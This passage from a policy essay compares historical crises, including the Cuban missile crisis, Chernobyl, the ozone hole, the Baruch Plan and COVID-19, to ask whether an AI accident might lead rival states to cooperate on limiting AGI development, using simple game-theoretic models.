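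New algorithms will not remove that advantage completely, because they do not protect messages that someone has already copied. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports the NSA's warning that America's adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of decrypting it later. Any capable intelligence service can do the same. Countries that migrate late will also leave more data for others to read eventually. Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030, more than three years after the two companies expect to finish.

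States outside the circle can follow the advice, but they also have reasons to look for the weaknesses themselves. They now know that the weaknesses exist, which makes an expensive search less risky, and they may have the means to find them. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026), a Reuters report, describes 63 weaknesses that researchers in Finland and China found in proposed Chinese standards with the help of Chinese models. The researchers rated 25 of these critical. This suggests that the chance of rediscovery, r, is higher than it was for browser flaws a decade ago. However, the standards are experimental, so the finding does not show that Chinese models could find the weaknesses that the American companies are withholding.

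A rival that did find them would face its own disclosure game. It could announce the discovery and help everyone migrate faster, or keep quiet and read what it could until the migration was complete. The publication of the Chinese results is a hopeful sign, but those researchers were testing standards that nobody yet relied on, and their government lost no source of intelligence by letting them publish.

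## Crises that led states to build institutions

After the warning of December 2026, every government knew that it shared a danger with its rivals. Some scholars think such moments give states their best chance to cooperate, because a disaster or near miss can change what leaders think they would lose by defecting. Five twentieth-century cases, beginning with the Cuban missile crisis, show how this can happen. All five ended in new institutions, so they cannot show how often crises have that effect.

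### How a shock can change the game

In the RAND example, an accident that raised both governments' estimates of the shared danger, c, from 1 to 3 would turn their prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. They would still have to trust each other, but a public disaster may help with that too, because each government knows that the other has seen it, whereas a private warning might persuade only one of them.

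A shock can also make racing more attractive. Suppose the same accident showed how powerful the technology was and doubled the first-mover advantage, A − B, from 8 to 16. The expected gain from accelerating alone would rise from 1.6 to 3.2. Because this is more than 3, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma.

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, published the best-known theory of these moments in 1984. As Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarizes it, problems, proposals and political conditions develop largely independently, and a policy can reach the agenda when they come together in a brief "policy window". Most windows close before anyone uses them. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that someone may have to prepare the solution in advance, because attention often moves to another problem before officials can consider the options from scratch.

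Thomas Birkland developed the theory's account of focusing events, which are sudden, rare and harmful. According to the encyclopedia article *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, such events can expose policy failures and mobilise people to correct them, but they work differently at different times and in different fields.

Kingdon studied the American federal government, where one set of officials can act once it has decided. Cooperation between states requires a policy window to be open in several capitals at once and a proposal that suits all of them.

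| Shock | What followed | In force or at work | Shock to agreement | Shock to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, ended 28 October 1962 | Hotline, 20 June 1963 | 20 June 1963 | 8 months | 8 months |
| | Partial test ban, 5 August 1963 | 10 October 1963 | 9 months | 11 months |
| Herstatt bank failure, 26 June 1974 | Basel Committee, December 1974 | February 1975 | 6 months | 7 months |
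| Report of the ozone hole, 16 May 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 16 September 1987 | 1 January 1989 | 28 months | 44 months |
| Chernobyl, 26 April 1986 | Convention on early notification, 26 September 1986 | 27 October 1986 | 5 months | 6 months |
| | Convention on assistance, 26 September 1986 | 26 February 1987 | 5 months | 10 months |
| Morris worm, 2 November 1988 | Computer Emergency Response Team, 14 November 1988 | 6 December 1988 | 12 days | 1 month |
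| | Network of response teams, later called FIRST, 1990 | 1990 | About 2 years | About 2 years |

The intervals in the last column partly reflect how the negotiators wrote the treaties. The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) needed the consent of only three states to enter into force, and three gave it on the first day. The Montreal Protocol needed at least 11 states accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. The intervals also leave out the work done before each shock, which in most cases had taken years.

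### Institutions for sharing information

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The crisis was a game of chicken, in which each side wanted the other to back down and both dreaded war. Messages between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev took hours to arrive, and Khrushchev had some of his read out on Moscow radio to save time. The following June, the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter line between their capitals. Kennedy (1963) called the agreement a first step towards reducing the risk of war by accident or miscalculation.

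Neither government wanted a war to begin by mistake, and the hotline left both better able to prevent one. It did not change the order of the payoffs, and in chicken a leader can even gain by being hard to reach, because a leader who cannot hear the other's threats will not give in to them. The operators exchanged regular test messages, so each government could see at once if the other stopped using the line properly, but neither could check whether a message was true.

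PNND, a network of parliamentarians who work on disarmament, traces the idea and drafts of a hotline between Washington and Moscow to 1954. The Cuban Missile Crisis gave the American and Soviet governments a reason to carry out a plan they already had.

Bankhaus Herstatt, a private bank in Cologne, lost heavily on foreign exchange, and the German authorities closed it on 26 June 1974, after the German banking day had ended. Some of its trading partners had already paid it in marks and were still waiting for dollars in New York. According to The Conversation's *Banking's future depends on learning lessons from the past*, the collapse halted international dollar clearing there and exposed a lack of coordination among national supervisors.

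Supervising banks' foreign branches was mainly a coordination problem. A branch could escape attention if each country's supervisor thought the other was responsible, and both countries would gain from agreeing who should do what. At the end of 1974, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, the main industrial economies, set up what became the Basel Committee. Its first agreement, the Concordat of 1975, gave the host country primary responsibility for checking that a foreign branch could meet its immediate payments. The parent bank's country was to check that the branch was solvent.

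*Basel banking supervisors and the construction of an international standard-setter institution* (Drach, 2018) shows from the Basel Committee's archives that it began as a kind of club, whose members wanted to learn from one another and share information but had no intention of harmonising their rules. Blunden, its first chairman, thought that no country would accept a supranational supervisor in the foreseeable future (*International co-operation in banking supervision*, 1977). He relied on personal trust, because officials more readily pass on a rumour about a bank to foreign colleagues they know well. In 1976, supervisors in four countries used these contacts to deal smoothly with the collapse of a small banking group.

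Breaches would have been hard to detect. A supervisor who kept quiet about a weak bank might be obeying a national secrecy law, and other supervisors might find out only when the bank failed. Peter Cooke, the second chairman, acknowledged in the Bank of England's *Developments in co-operation among banking supervisory authorities* that members had not fully carried out the Concordat in practice, and certainly not in law.

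The Concordat also shows how a crisis can lead institutions to adopt a solution that predates it. According to Goodhart's history of the Committee, the governors were worried about Herstatt, the currency markets and international capital flows. Responsibility for foreign branches had been the concern of the Groupe de Contact, an informal group of European supervisors that had met since 1972. The governors also wanted earlier warning of trouble, but the Committee soon decided that an international warning system would be impractical, and it made more progress on foreign branches. There was still the danger that one side of a currency trade would pay and the other would not, which had made Herstatt's failure so disruptive. Schenk (2024), in *Moving Money*, finds that banks took almost 30 years to develop an institutional response to it.

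Chernobyl exposed a different failure to share information. A reactor there exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government announced the accident only on 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear power station had detected the fallout. A government in this position is tempted to stay silent to avoid embarrassment, although its neighbours need the warning to protect their people. Before an accident, no government knows whether it will have the damaged reactor or be downwind of it, so nearly all gain from promising to warn each other. Silence also achieves little when the neighbours' instruments will detect a large release within days.

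In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident, states adopted one convention on notifying other states of accidents that could spread radiation across borders and another on emergency assistance. They could act that quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had issued guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. Neither convention required states to make reactors safer. States adopted a treaty on reactor safety only in 1994, and it left enforcement to national regulators.

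On 2 November 1988, a graduate student named Robert Morris released the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to another. He meant it as a harmless experiment, but it disabled thousands of machines on the early internet. According to Communications of the ACM's *Computer Security*, one warning sent from Harvard took 26 hours to reach the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, three miles away. Experts who knew one another stopped the worm by telephone and email, but they duplicated each other's work and sometimes proposed conflicting remedies. Within two weeks, the Pentagon's research agency had set up the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University as a single point of contact.

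Other organisations then formed their own teams, and a second worm showed that the teams needed a way to work together. *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020) describes how analysts at different sites studied the worm separately in 1989 and made small errors that kept them from realising they were all looking at the same program. In 1990, eleven teams formed the network that later became the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST).

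Each team gained from the others' discoveries but had to trust them not to leak what it shared, so the game resembled a stag hunt. FIRST's *Operational Framework* (1992) addressed the risk of leaks by letting whoever supplied information decide who else could see it. New members needed a nomination from an existing member and the approval of two-thirds of a steering committee, which could also expel members for failing to cooperate. Expulsion was a credible threat because it did little harm to the remaining members, although they might have had trouble tracing a leak to its source.

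FIRST is weaker evidence about rival governments than the other cases. Nine of its eleven founders were American government bodies, and the only foreign founder was a French group from a space research network. Teams from Japan and South Korea joined in 1998, and African teams in 2010. Some of the growth came from pressure as well as goodwill. When intruders used Australian universities' computers to attack American and European government sites in 1992, the universities had reason to fear losing their network connection, which NASA subsidised. They stopped the intruders and then formed a response team.

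The hotline, the Concordat, the accident conventions and FIRST mainly helped their members exchange information or divide up work. Members gave up little by taking part, so they had little reason to cheat. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would call such agreements shallow. A US–China channel for AI incidents would be shallow too, since each country could report its accidents faithfully while racing as hard as before.

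The Basel Committee eventually took on a harder problem. A country can help its banks win business abroad by letting them hold less capital against losses, but if every country does this, the whole banking system becomes more fragile. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the Committee did not address it until the Latin American debt crisis of the early 1980s. BIS's *History of the Basel Committee* records that in 1988 the Committee set the minimum ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets at 8 per cent, partly to remove an unfair competitive advantage. Japan, France and Germany had resisted a common standard. The case supports the institutionalists' hope that officials who start by exchanging information can later agree on real limits, although doing so took 14 years and a second crisis.

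### The partial test ban

In August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Each government wanted to test so that it could build better weapons, and each would have gained most by testing while its rivals held back. If all of them tested, they would spend a great deal to stay roughly level and spread radioactive fallout over their own people and everyone else's.

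The United States and the Soviet Union had already tried to stop nuclear testing without a treaty. In 1958 they began an informal moratorium, which Salem Press notes lasted less than three years. The Soviet Union ended it in September 1961 with a long series of tests that it must have prepared during the moratorium. The United States detected the explosions easily and resumed underground testing within two weeks. But it had not prepared to test in the atmosphere and was not ready to do so until the following April, so quick detection did not remove the advantage of moving first.

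Formal talks on a test ban had failed over verification. *Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, an encyclopedia article, explains that Western governments thought a promise they could not check was more dangerous than no treaty, while Soviet leaders maintained that no explosion could escape detection. The two sides disagreed most over underground tests, which could be mistaken for small earthquakes in instrument readings. Washington wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. In early 1963 it asked for at least seven inspections a year, but Moscow would accept no more than three.

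The negotiators avoided this problem by leaving underground tests out of the ban, unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. Each side could then detect a forbidden explosion from outside the other's territory, using aircraft that sampled the air and instruments that picked up shock waves. No government had to admit inspectors or reveal where its laboratories were. Once the three governments had given up on a comprehensive ban, they finished the talks in under two weeks.

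Leaving out underground tests also reduced the temptation to cheat, because a government could still develop most of the weapons it wanted. In the earlier grim trigger example, T − R is 0.6, and cooperation requires a δ of at least 0.375. If the permitted tests reduced T − R to 0.1 and left R and P unchanged, the minimum δ would fall to 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09.

The treaty also protected its members from being exploited. Any of them could withdraw if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. American military leaders supported the treaty on the condition that the United States kept testing underground and stayed ready to resume tests in the atmosphere, so that a surprise like the one in 1961 would do less harm. In Jervis's terms, these precautions raised S, the payoff from cooperating while the other side defects.

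For the same reasons, the treaty achieved less than its supporters had wanted. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks it did little to limit the superpowers' arms race but slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests more expensive. The treaty also greatly reduced fallout. France and China never signed and kept testing in the atmosphere for years, but neither was then strong enough for its tests to make the other three leave the treaty.

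The Cuban missile crisis was probably one of several causes of the Limited Test Ban Treaty. Kimball and Boese (2013), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, call the treaty the first negotiated to regulate the nuclear competition between the superpowers and note that it came only months after the crisis. But governments had already been working towards a ban for eight years. Both superpowers had also just completed large series of atmospheric tests, so they had less to learn from new ones, and the Soviet Union was quarrelling with China. The crisis gave both leaders a reason to accept a limited treaty that they could have agreed to earlier.

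### The Montreal Protocol

The ozone layer protects life on the ground from ultraviolet light. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy it. In March 1985 governments signed a framework convention in Vienna, but it committed them mainly to research and sharing information. Two months later British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. In September 1987, in Montreal, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, with ten extra years for developing countries.

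The Antarctic ozone hole is an unusual focusing event because scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused it when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. The hole made the danger vivid to the public, but the negotiators relied mainly on older forecasts of global ozone loss. Stronger evidence that CFCs were responsible emerged over the next few months, and in 1990 the members agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000.

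Countries faced different games. CFCs do the same damage wherever anyone releases them, as the OECD points out, so each country has a reason to let others make the cuts. But for the United States, the expected harm from skin cancer was so great that officials estimated it would gain from cutting even if nobody else did. Large American producers could also hope to sell substitutes. India and China were closer to a prisoner's dilemma. They still used few CFCs, wanted cheap refrigeration, and would enjoy most of the benefits of other countries' cuts without making any themselves.

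The economist Scott Barrett has given the most influential explanation of why such countries joined the Montreal Protocol. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), he argues that a treaty has to enforce participation as well as compliance, since a state that dislikes the rules can stay out. The Protocol did this with trade measures and payments. Members stopped trading CFCs with non-members, and a fund, agreed on in 1990 and operating from 1991, paid developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals.

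A simple formula shows how the two work together. Suppose joining costs a country J, staying out would cost it L if the whole world market were closed to it, and members control a share f of that market. If M is the payment for joining, the country joins when

fL + M ≥ J.

With no trade measures and no payments, the left side is zero, and the country stays out whatever the others do. If J is 3 and L is 5, to use illustrative numbers, a country that receives no payment joins once members control 60 per cent of the market. The game is then a stag hunt, in which each country wants to join if enough others do. The protocol could take effect only once its members accounted for two-thirds of consumption, which would put it past that point from its first day. A payment of 1 would lower the share needed to 40 per cent.

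India's decision to join the Montreal Protocol fits this account. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, which draws on Barrett's work, India at first refused to join and planned to expand CFC production. It signed in 1992, when its potential export market was shrinking and members were offering to help pay for the switch away from CFCs.

Some economists doubted that the Montreal Protocol had changed much, because voluntary treaties might only write down what states would have done anyway. *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* (Swanson and Mason, 2002) compared estimated CFC emissions with and without cooperation and concluded that the treaty had a real effect. The doubt is more reasonable about the United States, which had its own reasons to cut CFCs, than about countries that joined after the trade measures and payments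 had changed their incentives.

The protocol was also fairly easy to check. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, governments reported production and trade every year, and scientists could measure the gases in the air. In 2018 these measurements revealed a serious breach. Emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. Detection took more than five years, but the response still came in time because ozone damage builds up slowly, whereas a secret AGI project might succeed within five years.

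Trade measures worked partly because they cost members little. CFCs were a small part of world trade, and excluding outsiders protected members' producers from competition. Barrett warns that trade restrictions strong enough to enforce a climate treaty might lack credibility and legitimacy, since energy use affects almost everything a country sells.

Advanced chips are the closest equivalent in AI, because a few allied countries control their supply and could reserve them for states that accept inspection. But J would be very large for a government that thought AGI would decide its security, and L falls as China learns to make better chips. Payments are also limited. The fund could compensate India for more expensive refrigerators, but it would be much harder to compensate a state that gave up a chance of military dominance or feared that its rival had not done the same.

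## Crises that did not lead to cooperation, and what made the difference

In 1946 the United States, the only country with the atomic bomb, offered to give it up under international control. The offer failed and an arms race followed. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 sped it up. Two destructive computer worms in 2017 led to no new rules. Almost seven years after COVID-19 appeared, governments have still not finished the treaty it inspired. All these events alarmed governments, so alarm alone cannot explain why some crises lead to cooperation.

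### The Baruch Plan

Many of the scientists who built the atomic bomb feared that other countries would soon have it too. In January 1946, the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to propose controls. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace the American proposal to a report that the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and other consultants finished that March. The consultants thought inspectors alone could not stop governments from secretly making bombs. They wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. It would spread the plants among several countries so that no country would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed. In Jervis's terms, spreading the plants would have raised S, the payoff from being cheated.

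Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman chose partly because Congress trusted him, presented a tougher version on 14 June. It gave private industry a larger role and denied the great powers their United Nations veto over the punishment of violators. Baruch worried that a violation would leave too little time for a long debate about what to do. In his speech, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said that another country might need several years to build a bomb from scratch, but perhaps only 12 months if it seized one of the authority's plants.

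Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a plan of his own.

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | An international authority runs them | States keep them |
| Existing bombs | The United States disposes of them once controls are working | Their owners destroy them within three months |
| Inspection | Comes before disarmament | Two committees study the question |
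| Punishment | Fixed by treaty, with no veto | National laws, with the Security Council's veto intact |

Each plan required the other side to take the first serious risk. Baruch's began with a survey of uranium and thorium, which would have revealed Soviet resources while the United States was still making bombs. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its progress and of its ore, and that Washington wanted it to reveal both before deciding whether to continue. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to give up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reports that he told a committee that July that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

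Like Hume's farmers, neither government wanted to go first. Dividing an exchange into small steps can solve this problem, but here the steps were hard to match. The United States could stop halfway and keep its bombs, but the Soviet Union could not take back what inspectors had learned.

On 30 December 1946, the commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, called the vote a triumph for the American plan and described the veto over punishments as the only major disagreement. Gromyko had accepted that inspectors could settle routine matters by majority vote. But the report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union did have a veto, and the plan got no further.

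Historians disagree about how likely agreement ever was. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that several causes were each probably enough to prevent it. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. American planners wanted theirs to make up for their smaller army in Europe. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it what to attack in the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have helped, and think that only a very different situation, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or equal military power, might have made agreement possible.

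The best evidence that agreement was possible is that the Soviet position changed. Documents described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946. The dispute over the veto was also avoidable. As American critics said at the time, the other powers could act against a violator whatever the Security Council decided. However, Stalin may only have wanted to make his refusal look reasonable. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. If so, the game was a deadlock, and no order of steps would have led to agreement.

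American officials also misjudged how much they would gain by refusing to compromise. Many expected their monopoly to last well beyond the 1940s, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Two government science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. If the government had believed them, it would have valued the first-mover advantage less. The number of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

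### Sputnik

On 4 October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It harmed nobody, but a country that could launch it could probably also build a missile able to reach the United States. In terms of the RAND model, the launch made finishing first look more valuable and suggested to Americans that they were behind. It did not increase the shared danger, c, that might have made both sides want to slow down.

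A month later, an expert panel gave President Eisenhower's National Security Council the *Gaither Report* (1957). It warned that American bombers could be almost completely vulnerable to Soviet missiles by 1959, and that failing to act at once would be an unacceptable risk. In 1958 the United States created NASA and the military research agency now called DARPA, and began paying to train more scientists. Snead's *The Gaither Committee, Eisenhower, and the Cold War* credits the panel's recommendations with increases in defence spending.

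Much of the alarm was about a Soviet lead that did not exist. One American intelligence estimate projected that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles on launchers by mid-1961. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 election. In September 1961, with better information, the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) shows that they thought Moscow had built only a few of its cumbersome first missiles while it developed a better one. Khrushchev's boasts had helped to hide this. In the RAND model, a country races if it believes its rival is racing, even if that belief is mistaken.

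Sputnik did not end cooperation altogether. Soviet and Western experts met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 to study how to detect nuclear tests, and the informal moratorium began that autumn. The Office of the Historian's *Sputnik, 1957* therefore goes too far in stating that talk of a test ban faded for several years. American science advisers favoured a halt to testing partly because they thought it would preserve their country's technical lead, so concern about relative gains encouraged restraint in this case.

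The United Nations also set up a committee on the peaceful uses of outer space in 1958 and made it permanent a year later, according to UNOOSA's *COPUOS History*. The Soviet Union boycotted the first version, but the permanent committee helped negotiate the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit. The same shock sped up the missile race and led to an institution for space, where neither side yet had much to give up.

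### WannaCry, NotPetya and the United Nations experts

In May 2017, the WannaCry worm locked files on computers around the world and demanded payment to release them. British hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments. Six weeks later, attackers hid a second worm, NotPetya, in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It looked like ransomware, but its victims could not recover their files by paying. It spread to foreign companies with offices in Ukraine, including the Danish shipping company Maersk, which lost up to $300 million.

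| | WannaCry | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 12 May 2017 | 27 June 2017 |
| Estimated damage | From hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion | More than $10 billion |
| Washington's public attribution | North Korea, December 2017 | Russian military, February 2018 |
| First American sanctions | September 2018 | March 2018 |
| First European Union sanctions | July 2020 | July 2020 |

These estimates are rough because many victims never published their losses. The response was too slow to be much of a deterrent. Hackers attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics before any government had imposed sanctions over NotPetya, and American prosecutors later charged officers of one Russian military unit with both attacks.

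On 23 June 2017, a United Nations group of experts from 25 governments finished its talks without agreeing on a report. The WannaCry worm had struck six weeks earlier. NotPetya, which was more destructive, struck four days after the talks ended, so it cannot have affected the outcome. An earlier group had agreed on norms for states in 2015. The new group was supposed to go further, but it failed because its members disagreed about how a victim may respond when another state breaks the rules.

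ESIL's *The Codification of the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations* traces the failure to one paragraph of the draft report, which covered self-defence, the law of armed conflict, and countermeasures (normally unlawful steps that a state may take to make a wrongdoer stop). The United States wanted the report to explain how these laws apply in cyberspace. Cuba refused and, reportedly, so did Russia and China. Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017) condemned the refusal as irresponsible, arguing that no international lawyer could deny that the laws apply.

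According to The Cipher Brief, the objectors feared that the paragraph would encourage states to treat cyberattacks as armed attacks, and would favour those with the strongest cyber forces. A right to retaliate is most useful to a government that can identify an attacker and hit back. But cooperation through repeated dealings depends on retaliation, and governments that had agreed on what counted as defecting in cyberspace could not agree on how to punish it.

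The group also needed unanimity. If each of the 25 members had a 95 per cent chance of accepting the text, independently of the others, the chance that all would accept it would be 28 per cent, compared with 86 per cent for a group of three. Experts do not decide independently, since allies often vote together, but a larger group still gives more governments the power to block a report.

### SARS, COVID-19 and the Pandemic Agreement

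SARS, a severe respiratory disease, appeared in southern China in November 2002. The Chinese authorities did not report it to the World Health Organization (WHO) until February 2003, and they understated the number of cases in Beijing until April. The disease infected about 8,100 people and killed 774 before health workers contained it in July 2003. They could still contain it after the delay because most patients spread the virus only when they were clearly ill, so hospitals could find and isolate them.

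In 2005, WHO's members adopted new International Health Regulations. A government must now notify WHO within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may be an international emergency. WHO can also act on reports from other sources, so a government gains less by not reporting an outbreak. Members had asked for a revision in 1995, so work had begun long before SARS made it urgent.

The regulations do not penalize countries for failing to report outbreaks, and a country that does report one may suffer for it. When South Africa announced the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, dozens of countries restricted travel from southern Africa within days. Other countries benefited from the warning, while South Africa received something like the sucker's payoff.

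COVID-19 showed how little the International Health Regulations could do to prevent delay. WHO learned of the outbreak in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 from a public notice by the city's health authority, not from a report by the Chinese government. Chinese officials did not confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. If infections doubled every week, they would have increased about sevenfold in those 20 days. Late reporting was not the only problem, since many governments did little for weeks after WHO declared an emergency on 30 January.

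Governments then competed for vaccines. The charity Oxfam calculated that by September 2020, rich countries with 13 per cent of the world's population had reserved about half the expected supply of the leading vaccines. India, a major producer, largely stopped exports in the spring of 2021 to deal with its own outbreak. By the end of that year, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Sharing more doses would probably have saved more lives overall, but each government answered to its own citizens, who wanted to be vaccinated first.

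On 20 May 2025, WHO's members adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement, but they left its hardest part to an annex. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens. In return, participating companies would offer WHO a share, with a target of 20 per cent, of the vaccines, tests and treatments they made during a pandemic. Poorer countries fear they will give away data and get no medicines, while those with large drug companies fear promising medicines without reliable access to data.

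Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline and now hope to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September they had still not settled which pathogens the annex would cover or what a country must do when it detects one. Some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. Fearon expected this kind of hard bargaining over terms meant to last.

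Countries cannot sign the agreement until WHO's members adopt the annex, and 60 must then ratify it before it takes effect. The United States left the negotiations in January 2025 and WHO a year later. Eleven other countries, including Russia and Italy, abstained when a committee voted on the text. The American absence matters most, because the United States has several of the largest vaccine makers and could restrict their exports in an emergency.

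### What separated the successes from the failures

Five conditions might explain why some crises led to working institutions and others did not. In the table, a near miss counts as harm, and the seven more successful cases come first.

| Case | Visible harm to all sides | Checkable terms | Few key players | Existing draft or body | No decisive gain from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
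| Partial test ban | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Basel Committee | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear accident conventions | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Computer response teams | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Montreal Protocol | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Health regulations after SARS | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Baruch Plan | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Missile race after Sputnik | No | No | Yes | No | No |
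| UN cyber experts, 2017 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic Agreement | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |

The last condition fits best. None of the successful agreements required a state to give up something that might have let it dominate the others, whereas the Baruch Plan did, and an agreement to limit missiles after Sputnik would have seemed to. But this condition does not explain the other two failures, because no state could have conquered a rival by hoarding vaccines or blocking a paragraph on cyber law.

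The number of parties does not reliably predict whether a crisis will lead to cooperation. Two governments could have settled the main questions about the atomic bomb and did not, while dozens agreed to report nuclear accidents after Chernobyl. Existing drafts and organizations save time, but negotiators also had them in three of the four failures. Bank supervisors and computer response teams cooperated without terms that outsiders could easily check, probably because their members had little reason to cheat.

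The cyber and pandemic talks also both required governments to agree on terms that would help some of them much more than others. Members of the Montreal Protocol solved a similar problem by paying developing countries and restricting trade with countries that had not joined. The Pandemic Agreement offers medicines in exchange for data, but it has no comparable penalty for countries that stay out.

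Whether an agreement meets these conditions also depends partly on what negotiators ask for. The test ban left out underground tests, so it was easy to check and cheating brought little advantage. A comprehensive ban would have failed at least one of these conditions. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) draws a similar lesson for AI from the Baruch Plan, suggesting that limited, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. A narrow agreement is easier to reach, but it may leave the most dangerous activity unrestricted, as the test ban did.

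Eleven cases are too few to test five conditions. Even with only yes-or-no answers, there are 32 possible combinations, and most never occur in the table. The cases are also famous and their outcomes were known in advance, which makes it easy to see a decisive advantage wherever talks failed. Such lists also tend to omit near misses that led to nothing. In September 1983, for example, a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American missile attack, and no institution followed because the Soviet government kept the incident secret.

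We also cannot know what would have happened without each crisis. The partial test ban might have come anyway. Governments agreed in 1959 to keep military bases out of Antarctica, and in 1972 to ban biological weapons, without a comparable disaster prompting them. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the Baruch Plan is a single case, and that one large shock could have changed its outcome. They therefore recommend studying how the people involved formed their beliefs and made decisions, instead of relying mainly on the outcome.

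### Whether an AI disaster would be a useful warning

Some people who fear superintelligence hope for a warning shot, an AI accident bad enough to frighten governments but small enough to survive. History gives them some support, because governments acted quickly after Chernobyl. Governments may need such a warning more for AI than they did for nuclear weapons, because AI's accident risks, as Zaidi and Dafoe note, are subtler and can sound far-fetched.

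However, the warning might come too late. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance each year that AGI arrives. If governments took five months to reach an agreement after an accident, as they did after Chernobyl, the chance that AGI would arrive first would be about 9 per cent. It would be about 41 per cent if they took 28 months, as they did after the discovery of the ozone hole, and about 70 per cent at the pace of the Pandemic Agreement, which took more than five years to adopt. An accident is also more likely to involve a powerful system late in the race, when each side may think it is close to winning.

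Governments might also blame an accident on one country's carelessness, as American officials could after a Chinese accident and Chinese officials could after an American one. Suppose a country in the RAND example thinks its own systems are safe, and that it suffers a loss of 3 only if its rival races and finishes first. Accelerating alone is then worth 7.6 to it, mutual restraint 6, mutual acceleration 4.5 and restraint alone 2.3. These payoffs create a prisoner's dilemma, although the game would be a stag hunt if the country expected the same loss from either side's haste. A greater danger would not encourage cooperation, because it would leave the gain from accelerating alone unchanged and make the country even less willing to hold back while its rival raced.

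Countries that blame a crisis on a rival can still reach some agreements with it. Western governments could blame Chernobyl on Soviet reactor design and still want to hear about the next accident, and they could sign a convention on early warning without changing their own reactors. A country that thought only its rival was reckless would have to concede much more to accept a limit on AI development.

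An accident might also show governments what AI could do for their armed forces. Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed the world how terrible atomic war was, but they also led Stalin to speed up his bomb programme and Britain to restart its own. Baruch told the United Nations that "the terror created by weapons has never stopped man from employing them". With the numbers in the RAND example, an accident makes restraint more attractive only if the increase in the shared danger is more than one-fifth of the increase in the value of finishing first. An accident in which an AI shut down a country's power grid could easily fail that test, because generals might see the AI as a potential weapon even if safety researchers saw a loss of control.

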